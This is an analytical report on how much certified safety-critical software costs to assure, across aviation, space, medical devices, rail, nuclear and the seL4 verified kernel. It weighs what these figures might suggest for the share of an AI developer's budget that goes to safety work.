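# What the cost of certifying safety-critical software suggests about AI safety budgets

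## What is certified software, and how is the cost of assurance counted?

Certified software is software that a regulator or accredited body has accepted for a use in which failure could do serious harm. It flies airliners, shuts down chemical plants and controls the dose from radiotherapy machines. To get it accepted, the developer has to produce evidence that it is safe, which can account for a large share of the total development cost. That share is one possible guide to how much of an AI developer's budget should go to safety.

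Approval exists because the people at risk cannot check the software themselves. A passenger cannot inspect flight-control code, and a successful test flight proves very little about a fault that might appear once in millions of hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) treats every kind of safety certification as the scrutiny of an argument. The developer makes claims about safety, gathers evidence about the system, and argues that the evidence justifies the claims. The argument has to hold even when components fail or conditions around the system are abnormal. For example, an airliner may have an automatic extinguisher in case of fire in the cargo hold, but engineers then have to ask what happens if it fails or goes off when there is no fire. Safety work is mixed with design work from the start, which is one reason it is hard to say what the safety work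 alone cost.

### Who approves it, and on what evidence

Aviation authorities certify an aircraft, engine or propeller and approve the software as part of it, not by itself (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*). The US authority, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), leaves much of the checking to designated engineering representatives, whom it approves but manufacturers employ. According to Rushby, European agencies charge applicants a fee for oversight, while the FAA does not. An American applicant therefore pays for part of the oversight through its own payroll, while a European applicant pays a fee. Published cost figures may or may not include either expense.

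Other industries handle assurance differently. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards, the vendor picks a private testing laboratory and another body oversees the laboratories. In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) warn that a vendor can look for the laboratory that charges least or checks least. In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages medical device manufacturers to consider recognised standards, including IEC 62304 for medical software. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal performance standards, and the main standard for automotive electronics, ISO 26262, is voluntary.

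Aviation has the most fully documented procedure. For the program that moves fuel between an aircraft's tanks, engineers first ask how the fuel function as a whole could fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft. The function could stop, pump the wrong amount or pump when nobody wanted it to. The worst effect determines the software's criticality level, the grade a standard gives to software according to how much harm its failure could cause. The manufacturer and the regulator then agree on which regulations apply, and the manufacturer proposes a way to meet them.

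For software, applicants almost always follow DO-178C, the guidance by which aviation authorities judge airborne software. The law doesn't require it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance, but not the only one, and expects an applicant who chooses it to satisfy every objective for the software's level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a testing-tool vendor's summary, divides the work into planning, development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of which versions of files and documents belong together), quality assurance and liaison with the authority. Each system requirement for the fuel program must be traceable to software requirements, then to more detailed ones, then to source code, and every piece of code must be traceable back to a requirement. Reviewers read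 the documents, testers run the program against its requirements, and analysts step in where testing would be inconclusive or too expensive. Their analysis can include formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software has a stated property.

The finished file contains plans, requirements, design descriptions, code, test procedures and results, reports on how much of the code the tests exercised, and a list of problems found. The designated engineers review the work at several stages, ending with a final audit. The applicant submits part of the file to the FAA and must make the rest available on request.

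Some regulators ask instead for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This gives the applicant more freedom to choose its methods. Rushby thinks safety cases could give stronger assurance at lower cost, because a general standard requires some work that a particular system does not need. But the assurance depends heavily on the quality of the argument, and an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

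### The basic terms

Verification means checking, by review, test, analysis or proof, that software meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements were the right ones. The fuel program passes verification if it pumps exactly as its requirements state, but it passes validation only if pumping that way keeps the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied. The difference matters in practice. Rushby blames most software errors on faulty requirements rather than faulty code, and Van Eikema Hommes says the same of most software-related accidents.

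Assurance is all the work done to justify confidence in a system: verification, safety analysis, independent review, quality assurance and the records that show this work was done. Certification is the decision by a regulator or accredited body that the assurance evidence meets a standard. Most of what people loosely call "the cost of certification" is the cost of the assurance work that comes before that decision.

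### How standards grade software

An airliner's flight-control software gets more thorough assurance than its seat-back entertainment software. Each of the main standards has a scale of assurance levels, and higher levels require more work. DO-178C, for example, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, by Rapita Systems' count.

| Standard | Domain | Levels, least to most demanding | What decides the level |
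|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Airborne software | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the worst failure, from no safety effect (E) to catastrophic (A) |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial electronic safety systems | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1, 2, 3, 4 | How unlikely the failure of a safety function has to be |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM (no safety grade), then automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure to the situation, and how well people can control it |
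| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | A, B, C | Worst injury still possible after safety measures outside the software |
| Common Criteria | Security of IT products | Evaluation assurance levels (EAL) 1 to 7 | Depth of evaluation; the standard has no rule tying it to harm |

Level A is the most demanding grade for software in an aircraft but the least demanding in a pacemaker. The more serious problem is that the scales measure different things, so a cost figure for the top of one does not apply to the top of another.

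A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of failure probability. Engineers Ireland puts SIL 4 between one failure in a hundred million hours and one in a billion. A SIL applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure climbs, and not to a whole system, according to the standards body's wording in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*. Aviation has a similar number, about one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, but it applies to the failure condition, and DO-178C does not require measuring a failure rate for the software.

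ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 to cars, scores each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). In the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, the sum of the scores determines the level. A sum of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM (quality management). Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of a driver who leaves a motorway on a curved ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar cannot cope with the bend, and the car may run into the one ahead. The hazard gets the highest severity score but is graded QM, because the situation is fairly rare and the standard's examples rate it as easy to control. (Other driving situations could still raise the final grade, since the worst one counts.) DO-178C considers only severity, so rarity and ease of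 control cannot lower the level.

In medicine, the software's safety class depends on the harm it could still contribute to, given the safeguards around it. Class C covers death or serious injury, class B covers lesser injury, and class A covers software that poses no unacceptable risk. The consultancy Johner Institute advises manufacturers that a safeguard outside the software, such as a motor that physically cannot turn too fast, can lower the class and so reduce the documentation. The software then looks cheaper to assure, but some of the cost has moved into the hardware. A draft second edition of the standard, IEC 62304, would merge classes B and C, leaving two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the new edition may not be published until 2029.

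Unlike the other standards, Common Criteria gives no guidance on which assurance level (EAL) a product needs. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012) found this in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, when they tried to match EALs to safety levels. A high EAL therefore indicates how thoroughly a product was evaluated, but little about how much damage its failure would do. Ferreira and colleagues explain that vendors can no longer choose an EAL in American evaluations. Products must instead conform to an approved Protection Profile, a set of security requirements for their type.

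### Three ways to state the cost

Writers on certified software report its cost in three ways. The assurance share is assurance cost divided by total development cost. Certification overhead is the increase in total cost compared with building the same software to ordinary commercial practice. Cost per line is total development cost divided by the number of lines of code delivered.

People often quote shares and overheads as if they were interchangeable, and they are not, because ordinary software also gets tested. Let the ordinary version of a program cost 1, and let a fraction *t* of that go on verification. Certification then raises the total by a fraction *o*, all of it assurance. The new total is 1 + *o*, the assurance inside it is *t* + *o*, and so

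assurance share = (*t* + *o*) / (1 + *o*).

Suppose the ordinary version costs $100 a line, including $30 for verification, and certification adds $50. The certified version then costs $150 a line, of which $80, or 53%, is for assurance. So "50% more", "half the budget" and "$150 a line" can all describe the same project.

| Verification in ordinary practice (*t*) | Share if overhead is 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
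|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 47% | 60% | 73% |
| 30% | 44% | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| 40% | 52% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Solving the formula for *o* gives *o* = (share − *t*) / (1 − share). A share of one half means an overhead of 60% if ordinary projects spend 20% on verification, but only 20% if they spend 40%. A share therefore doesn't show how much certification added unless the ordinary baseline is also given. The share also rises more slowly as the overhead grows. With *t* at 30%, going from double the ordinary cost to triple raises the share only from 65% to 77%.

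The assumption that all of the extra cost is assurance may be wrong. At level A, DO-178C calls for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers must derive those tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code they exercise. Rushby observes that this forces them to write requirements nearly as detailed as the code. An accountant could count writing those requirements as either assurance or development. If only half of the extra $50 counts as assurance, the share drops from 53% to 37% for the same project.

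Each of the three measures has a weakness. A share can be calculated from one project's accounts, but it depends on what the project counts as assurance. Testing is part of verification, which is part of assurance, so the share for testing alone will be lower than the share for either of the others. The share also depends on what the standard covers. IEC 62304 excludes validation and final release of the device (IEC catalogue entry for *Medical device software*, 2015), so a budget for complying with it excludes them too. Overhead is the number a manager would most like to have, but calculating it requires a comparison with software that, in most cases, nobody built. Cost per line is easy to compute, but it is hard to compare across projects because wages, dates and ways of counting lines differ. It can also rise when spending does not. If the developer of the $150-per-line program removes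 a tenth of its lines as dead code, at no extra cost, the figure rises to $167.

AI developers don't keep accounts under these headings, but there are rough counterparts. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and it most resembles the design work that makes a product safe. Evaluations test what an AI model can do and how it behaves, in order to judge its risks, and they come closest to verification and validation. Safeguards are filters, classifiers and monitors that run alongside a model to catch misuse or dangerous behaviour, much as a second, independent system in a medical device checks the output of the first. R&D compute is the computing power used to develop models rather than serve customers. It belongs mainly in the denominator, as a development cost, but the portion used for alignment research and evaluations also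 belongs in the numerator. A company that puts many researchers but little compute into safety will therefore have a high safety share when measured by staff and a low one when measured by R&D compute, even in the same year.

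## How much of aviation and space software effort goes to assurance?

Assurance is usually said to take half or more of the effort on aircraft software. That may well be right, but the figure comes from estimates and from people repeating them, not from project accounts. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) called the cost of projects that deliver highly dependable software "often exorbitant". Calculating a percentage requires project records, which companies are reluctant to release. The most detailed published data on level A flight-control software comes from two companies that both stayed anonymous.

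### Two companies with published project data

One is a Brazilian supplier with about 200 software engineers, known in print by the pseudonym Harpia. Between June 2013 and December 2017 it built software for a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Harpia wrote the control laws, self-tests and failure handling, while an American supplier wrote the low-level software that interacts with the hardware.

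At the planning stage the team estimated the effort with COCOMO II, a general cost model for software projects. The model multiplies a constant, the size of the program raised to a power, and a set of adjustments:

effort in person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.1107 × 1.767

The team based the size, 140,000 lines, on experience with similar projects. The exponent comes from five ratings of the project and the organisation, such as how rigid the process is and how well the team works together. Because the exponent is above 1, doubling the program's size more than doubles the work. The last number is the product of 16 multipliers. High required reliability (1.26), complexity (1.34) and heavy documentation (1.23) raised the estimate, while skilled programmers (0.76), low staff turnover (0.81) and good tools (0.78) lowered it.

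| | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 140,000 | about 170,000 |
| Effort, in person-months of 152 hours | 1,257 | 1,780 |
| Duration | 30.6 months | 54 months |
| Average team | 41 people | 33 people |

The project overran its estimate by 523 person-months, or 42%. (The published error is 40%, but the formula printed with it divides by actual effort, which gives 29%.) The published explanation is that COCOMO II doesn't allow for the reviews, coverage analysis and independent checking that DO-178C requires at level A. A simpler explanation, which covers more of the gap, is that the program turned out larger than expected. With 170,000 lines, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months, which accounts for 58% of the overrun. The estimate also left out the 14% that the model adds when managers plan a compressed schedule, as Harpia's did. With both corrections, the formula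 gives 1,778 person-months, almost exactly the real figure, though the match is partly luck because the project took far longer than planned. Even so, the overrun is weak evidence that certification takes effort the model misses, especially as the reliability and documentation multipliers already covered some of the certification work.

Harpia's project actually took 270,560 hours, or 1.6 hours per line, which is about five lines per eight-hour day. The true number of lines per day was lower if the line count includes the American supplier's code but the hours do not include its work.

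Harpia's hours are not divided into development and assurance, but its headcounts allow a rough estimate of the split. The project had 7 people in planning, 12 in requirements, 40 in design, 45 in coding, 50 in integration and 55 in verification. If each stage lasted nine months, those headcounts would add up to 1,881 person-months, within 6% of the actual total, so equal stages are a tolerable guess. Verification would then account for 26% of the effort, and verification and integration together for 50%. The 26% probably understates assurance, because a DO-178C project also reviews its requirements, design and code during the earlier stages.

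The other company maintains a certified flight-control system. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two of the company's level A projects. One followed the traditional sequence of stages, and the other used Scrum, in which a team delivers working software in short cycles. The Scrum project needed 76% less effort per requirement.

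This large apparent saving is unreliable because it is measured per requirement, and the Scrum team split its requirements more finely, as Umer acknowledges. A team that writes four requirements where another writes one will report 75% less effort per requirement for the same total effort. Umer normalised the data but still lists the difference as a limitation.

About 90% of the team said that under the old method, planning and documentation had often taken more time than developing the software, and 70% said that Scrum made them repeat verification work, such as coverage analysis and regression tests, in every sprint. A method like this could lower a project's total cost and still raise the share spent on assurance. For example, if the total falls from 100 to 60 while verification falls only from 50 to 36, verification's share rises from 50% to 60%.

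### Where "half or more" comes from

The earliest source of the claim that verification takes half or more of avionics software cost has not been traced, so it is unclear whether someone first measured, estimated or simply asserted it. Several later statements also suggest a high share, though each uses a different numerator.

The most explicit estimate is in a paper from Munich, *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020), which reports that software at level C, the middle grade, can cost over 150% more than good consumer software. The baseline is a developer at level 2 or 3 of CMMI, a five-level scale of how disciplined an organisation's processes are. The paper cites the figure from an earlier source, and "can" suggests an expensive case rather than an average one.

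An overhead of 150% means that the added cost makes up 60% of the total. If ordinary practice spends 20% to 40% on verification and all of the added cost is assurance, the assurance share is 68% to 76% of the total. If only half of the added cost is assurance, the share is 38% to 46%. Whether a 150% overhead supports "half or more" therefore depends on how much of the added cost is assurance.

Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-systems engineers, uses a lower overhead in *Toyota's Expensive Software*. He assumes that the very best avionics code costs twice as much as typical commercial firmware, and calls this assumption pessimistic. Assurance would then make up 60% to 70% of the total cost if all of the increase is assurance, and 35% to 45% if half of it is.

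Ganssle also cites work by Benediktsson that challenges the idea of a large overhead. Benediktsson found that producing the best possible software costs nothing extra for a team with highly disciplined processes, but 70% more for a team with ad hoc processes. The work covered the industrial standard IEC 61508, not the aviation standard, and Ganssle applies the result only to writing the code, excluding certification, which he says takes a huge effort. If the result carries over to aviation, most of a disciplined company's extra spending goes on demonstrating quality to someone else.

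Aviation Week's undated article *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification had come to cost the avionics maker Rockwell Collins more than product development. The article attributes this to the hurdles of getting approval in several countries and to more integrated and connected cockpits. The comparison appears to be based on the company's own accounts. It covers whole products, including hardware, so certification's share of the cost for software alone could be higher or lower.

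The most important detail is that this had happened "for the first time", which means that certification had previously cost one of the industry's large suppliers less than development did. Either "half or more" was not true of that company for most of its history, or the company recorded much of its verification as development. Both are possible, and the second would be consistent with the difficulty of separating verification from development in every source.

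Counting the standard's requirements gives a similar number. Of the 71 objectives that DO-178C sets at level A, 43, or 61%, concern verification. But this share doesn't measure effort, because one objective may take an afternoon and another may occupy a test team for a year.

### Lines per day and dollars per line

Productivity figures are more common than figures for the share of effort spent on assurance, and some have been passed from source to source. In *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) survey a tool that searches programs for errors mathematically. To show what such a tool might save, they state that developers at level A produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day, that each line costs about $100, and that full certification of a complex avionics system costs more than $25 million and usually takes five years or more.

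The range of 3 to 12 lines comes from a blog post, *Cost of highly safety critical software*, by the embedded systems specialist Philip Koopman (2018). He copied it from a report on the website of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. That report covers flight-critical radios under DO-178B, the predecessor of the current standard. It labels these rates "industry experience", and Koopman notes that the report's other cost models are less pessimistic.

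The consultancy Solcept's page *What is the Development Effort?* lists what appears to be the same report, names Rockwell Collins as its author, and notes that its "industry averages" have no known source. The averages can therefore be traced only to professional judgement. Solcept's own range for the two highest levels, 400 to 2,500 hours per thousand lines of code, draws on Koopman's post, so it isn't independent support.

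Harpia's five lines a day falls inside the range. *Making Safety-Critical Software Development Affordable with Static Analysis*, a vendor paper from CodeSecure, gives the same figure for safety-critical systems, or roughly 1,000 lines a year, and attributes it to Benediktsson in 2000. In Koopman's experience, a well-run team can write up to 16 lines a day of solid software that is important but not life-critical.

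The survey also cites Koopman's post for the $100 figure, but the post contains no cost per line. Dantas and his co-authors say the figure follows from the productivity range at typical American engineering costs. That range is too wide to give a single figure. At 3 to 12 lines a day, $100 a line means an engineer costs between $300 and $1,200 a day. If an engineer costs $800 a day, the range implies $67 to $267 a line.

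The survey's $100 figure may have another origin. The tool vendor Synopsys says DO-178 certification typically costs $25 to $100 per line. Read literally, that is the cost of certification alone, on top of writing the software, whereas the survey's $100 is the whole cost. If ordinary code costs $30 a line, adding $100 for certification would bring the total to $130, compared with $100 in the survey.

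The $25 million comes from a 2017 trade article, and the survey does not give the size of the system. At $100 a line, $25 million would pay for 250,000 lines. A team of 33 working at Harpia's rate would need about six and a half years to produce them, which agrees with "five years or more". The survey's figures are therefore consistent with one another and with a real project, although none is a measurement.

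The Boeing 787 is harder to reconcile with a figure of $100 a line. The trade publication All About Industries, in an article with material from the testing-tool company Parasoft, reports that the plane's 6.5 million lines of code cost $4 billion to design, develop and test. That is about $615 a line; at $100 a line, the total would have been $650 million. Airliners also carry a good deal of software below level A, which should lower the average cost per line. Either the $4 billion covers work well beyond the software itself, such as testing it in complete systems, or $100 is far too low for a large airliner.

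The baseline is the cost of ordinary embedded software. Koopman's earlier post *Embedded Software Costs $15-$40 per line of code* (2010) puts relatively robust, well-designed industrial code at the top of that range. In 2018, Ganssle used $20 to $40 for everything from requirements to release. Developers often tell him that they write 100 to 300 lines a day, but they count only the hours spent coding. Comparing their figures with a rate of five lines a day for certified software would make certified development look misleadingly slow, because that rate also covers writing requirements and running tests.

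### Space software

There is less evidence for spacecraft. It includes a productivity figure from Germany and a well-known price from the United States, but no figure for the share of effort that goes to assurance.

The German figure comes from a Software Engineering Radio podcast interview with Hans-Joachim Popp of DLR, the German aerospace centre, as reported by the blogger John D. Cook. Popp's organisation writes about 12 lines of tests for each line of production code. Junior developers write the code and senior developers look for faults in it. Output is about 0.6 lines an hour, or roughly five a day, the same as Harpia's. Cook was unsure whether that counts only production code. If it includes the tests, output is about one line of production code every three working days.

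The ratio of 12 to 1 means that 92% of the lines DLR writes are tests, but it doesn't measure the share of effort. Test code is often repetitive, while a line of production code may have taken days of analysis. The ratio also leaves out the senior developer's review, which is assurance but produces no code.

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the standard example of what near-perfect code costs. Ganssle calls it the best code ever written, with one bug per 400,000 lines, and puts its cost at $1,000 a line, though he cites no source for the price. That is 25 to 50 times his figure for ordinary firmware. If the whole difference went to assurance, assurance would make up about 97% of the cost, which is hard to believe because the team also had to design the software. The price presumably includes a great deal besides checking. A staff count and an annual budget for the Shuttle team would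 show how much, but Ganssle gives neither.

NASA also runs independent verification and validation, in which a team separate from the developers checks the software and its requirements. Umer describes a 2019 proposal by Smith and colleagues for the Orion spacecraft, which had the independent checkers work in step with the developers' sprints, starting with the features most critical to the mission. The change reduced rework and let the checkers report defects sooner. The published evidence covers these effects on the schedule but not the cost of NASA's programme. This is a significant gap, because a separate team can have a separate budget, which should in principle make independent checking the easiest part of assurance to price. Dividing the programme's cost by the budgets of the projects it reviews would give a direct price for independence.

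### The figures side by side

Each row gives what the figure counts and what it divides by. A date of "undated" means the page carries none.

| Source and year | Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpia flight controls, 2013–2017 | 1.6 hours a line (about 5 lines a day) | All project hours | Lines delivered | Measured on one project; supplier's part unclear |
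| Harpia, reconstructed | 26% to 50% | Verification stage, without and with integration | Total effort | Inferred from headcounts, assuming equal stages |
| Dmitriev and colleagues, 2020 | Over 150% | Added cost at level C | Cost of good consumer software | Second-hand; an upper case |
| Ganssle on Toyota, undated | 100% | Added cost of the best avionics code | Cost of commercial firmware | Assumption |
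| Aviation Week, undated | Over 100% | Certification cost | Product development cost | One company; includes hardware |
| Koopman, 2018 | 3 to 12 lines a day | Lines at level A | Working days | Professional judgement, original data unknown |
| CodeSecure, undated | 5 lines a day | Lines of safety-critical code | Developer days | Vendor, citing work from 2000 |
| Dantas and colleagues, 2026 | About $100 | Total cost at level A | Lines | Derived from Koopman's range; wage not given |
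| Dantas and colleagues, 2026 | Over $25 million | Full level A certification | One complex system | Second-hand, from a trade article |
| Synopsys, undated | $25 to $100 | Certification cost | Lines | Vendor's statement |
| All About Industries, undated | About $615 | Design, development and testing of Boeing 787 software | Lines | Trade press with vendor material |
| Cook on DLR, undated | 0.6 lines an hour | Lines, probably production code | Working hours | Interview, second-hand |
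| Ganssle on the Shuttle, 2018 | $1,000 | Cost of flight software | Lines | Assertion without a source |

For aviation software at the more demanding levels, these figures support an assurance share of roughly one third to three quarters. "Half or more" is within that range, but it holds only if most of the added cost of certified software counts as assurance. The productivity figure of about five lines of code per person per day is more reliable, because a project with recorded hours supports it. The evidence doesn't support any estimate of the assurance share for space software.

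## How much do other regulated software domains spend on assurance?

Some published percentages outside aviation are higher still, but few are about software. The best-known figure for medical devices is close to 80%, and much of that money pays for clinical trials. The fullest account of the work needed to assure software itself comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel. Proving it correct took about nine times as much work as building it.

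### Medical devices

American device makers have two main routes to market. For a low- or moderate-risk device, the maker usually files a 510(k) notification, which compares the device with one already on sale. A novel, high-risk device needs premarket approval (PMA), which normally rests on clinical trials. In 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 devices through 510(k) and approved 15 original PMA applications.

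For *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, Makower, Meer and Denend (2010) asked companies what each FDA route cost them. On average, a 510(k) device cost about $31 million from concept to clearance, of which $24 million (77%) went on stages linked to the FDA. A PMA device cost $94 million, of which $75 million (79%) went on those stages. Neither total includes the cost of sales, marketing or getting insurers to pay for the device.

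The answers came from 204 companies, about 20% of the 1,023 American device makers that were publicly traded or backed by venture capital. A manufacturers' association sent the survey to its 260 members, and 80 (31%) gave telephone interviews. A venture capital association asked its members to forward the survey to the companies they had invested in. If all 750 or so of those companies received it, the response rate was 17%, with 131 usable replies.

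Both associations supported the study, which argues that the FDA is slow and unpredictable. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data and the arithmetic but did not assess the method. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that companies with a grievance may have been more willing to respond, though some aggrieved companies told them they did not respond because they feared retribution. They also infer from the high average costs that most respondents were developing innovative devices that needed clinical data. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence about a typical 510(k) device, which is a modest variation on an existing product.

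A bigger difficulty is how the survey calculated spending on "stages linked to the FDA". Respondents estimated how many months each stage took and how much they spent per month, and the researchers multiplied the two. The median respondent had 33 employees, and most worked on a single family of products, so monthly spending was probably the whole company's running costs. If a reviewer at the FDA leaves and the application sits for six months, the "regulatory" share rises even though nobody has done any more assurance work.

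In *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022) modelled the cost of developing high-risk therapeutic devices such as pacemakers, which make up less than 1% of the devices the FDA approves each year. They also divided the earlier survey's PMA figure into the same three stages they used for their own estimate.

| Stage | Makower and colleagues, PMA devices | Sertkaya and colleagues |
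|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical (design, prototypes, bench and animal tests) | about 30% | 37% |
| Clinical trials | about 50% | 60% |
| FDA review and approval | about 20% | 3% |
| Total, in 2018 dollars | $119 million | $54 million |

The two sources differ most on the approval stage. Sertkaya and colleagues used an estimate of $1.9 million for it. The survey figure is about $19 million (20% of $94 million), enough to keep a company going for about two years at the $740,000 a month that respondents reported for this stage. The survey figure appears to include the cost of staying in business during the review, while the model's figure covers only the review.

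The model also has weaknesses. Its $30.7 million clinical figure comes from data on the average main trial, which has 565 patients at about $54,000 each. But its $20 million figure for nonclinical work is the average of nine experts' opinions, and the uncertainty range for the $54 million total is $25 million to $200 million.

Neither source lists software costs separately. Clinical trials test whether a device is safe and works in patients, which is closer to validating the whole product than to verifying its code. Software testing would fall mostly in the nonclinical stage, together with all the design work, so software assurance before the trials cannot be more than 37% of the model's total and must be far less. If software took half of the nonclinical budget, and assurance took half of the software budget, software assurance would make up only about 9% of the cost of the device.

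The shares also change substantially once the cost of failed devices is included. Only about 14% of devices that enter nonclinical development reach the market, so Sertkaya and colleagues divide the $20 million by that probability and get about $146 million per approved device. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere brings the total to $522 million. Nonclinical work is then 85% of the cost, trials are 15%, and FDA review is 0.5%. A company could therefore make regulation look cheap or ruinous by choosing which total to use as the denominator.

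### Cars, railways and nuclear control

For automotive software, Solcept publishes planning ranges for total project hours, without showing what share goes to assurance rather than development. It allows 125 to 500 hours per thousand lines of code at the two lower ISO 26262 levels (ASIL A and B). For the two higher levels (ASIL C and D), it uses the same range as for the most critical aviation software, 400 to 2,500 hours, so that range is not independent evidence about cars.

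Railway signalling falls under EN 50128, a European standard for railway control and protection software, and nuclear safety systems fall under IEC 60880. Certification has become one of the most expensive parts of developing a new signalling product and can dominate the schedule, but this description is not based on a measurement. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) covers two of the projects most worth examining: the software in the computers that trip the reactor shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear station, and SACEM, a railway signalling system. Both predate the current editions of the standards. This comparison gives no percentage for rail or nuclear software, although the projects may have kept accounts.

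Another of the survey's 12 cases does have a full breakdown of effort. In 1989, Praxis, a British software company, finished a set of design tools for a commercial client. No safety regulator was involved, but Praxis worked under a formal quality standard and wrote 350 pages of mathematical specification for the main part of the system. Requirements took 7% of the effort, specification 29%, development 50%, and testing and delivery 14%.

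The 14% leaves out some assurance work. Praxis counted unit tests, which check small pieces of code individually, as development. The formal specification also contributed to assurance by giving the testers a precise statement of what each part should do. Including it raises the share to 43%, even with unit tests still counted as development. A railway or nuclear project that used Praxis's headings could report a low assurance share while doing a great deal of assurance.

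### High-security software and the seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. The seL4 kernel is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as possible, including the device drivers, out of the kernel. The remaining code manages memory, switches between programs, passes messages and controls which resources each program may use. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that this code comes to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

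The team first wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language easier to reason about than C. That took about two person-years, including design, documentation and testing. Rewriting it in C took about two person-months, for a total of 2.2 person-years.

Proving the seL4 microkernel correct took about 20 person-years. About 9 of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the rest went into a two-step proof. The first step took 8 person-years and showed that a detailed design, translated automatically from a Haskell prototype, does what a shorter, more abstract specification requires. The second took just under 3 and showed that the C code does what the detailed design requires.

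Invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does, took 80% of the effort in the first step. For example, the kernel keeps lists in which each item points forward to the next and back to the previous one, and one invariant is that the two sets of pointers always match. The team had to show that no operation in the kernel could break this match, including operations that don't edit the list. The proof needed more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated.

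Klein and colleagues proved functional correctness, which means that the C code always behaves as the abstract specification says. The kernel therefore cannot crash or get stuck in an endless loop, and a malicious program cannot subvert it with malformed requests, provided that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are all correct. The proof covers the version for one family of ARM processors, running on a single processor. Klein and colleagues also point out that a proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want. Aviation has the same gap between verification and validation.

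How expensive this looks depends on what happens to the 9 person-years of tools.

| What counts as proof effort | Building, person-years | Proof, person-years | Proof's share | Total cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reusable tools | 2.2 | 20 | 90% | $362 |
| Only work specific to seL4 | 2.2 | 11 | 83% | about $210 |
| The team's estimate for a similar new kernel | 2 | 6 | 75% | $127 |

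The first and last prices are from the team's 2014 accounts, which give a total of 22.7 person-years, and the middle one uses the same rate of about $139,000 per person-year. An older total of about 25 person-years still appears on the website of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. In a post to the seL4 mailing list, Toby (2015), a researcher at NICTA, the Australian laboratory where the group then worked, recommended treating the 2014 accounts as authoritative. In those accounts, the team counted each person's effort week by week for some later work, but its figures for the main proof are conservative estimates.

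These numbers are often quoted as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, disputes the first two figures. Heiser writes that only 11 of the person-years were specific to seL4, and that people wrote only 165,000 of the lines, while software generated the rest. His deeper objection is to dividing proof by code at all, because a project can improve that ratio by proving less. For example, proving that a sorting function's output is in order is easier than proving that the output also contains exactly the numbers that went in, yet the code is the same in both cases.

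Multiplying $362 by the length of a larger program would not give the cost of verifying it. Heiser cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the formal statement it proves, so a statement twice as long would need about four times as much proof. Splitting a system into independent modules reduces the proof needed, to a tenth for ten equal modules in Heiser's simplified calculation. A microkernel is hard to split this way because nearly everything in it is connected to everything else.

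The connections also make changes laborious to verify. One late improvement to how programs reply to each other touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again. But the main proof reduced the work needed for later ones. The team proved the kernel's security properties in about 4 person-years because it could work mostly on the abstract specification. Showing that the compiled program matches the C code took another 2 person-years and removed the need to trust the compiler.

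A standard estimating program put an ordinary kernel of the same size at 4 person-years. The verified kernel took between five and six times as much effort, and the team forecast that the next one would take twice as much as an ordinary kernel. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the gap at a factor of two to three. That range fits the forecast and nearly fits the actual effort excluding the tools, but it does not fit the total effort.

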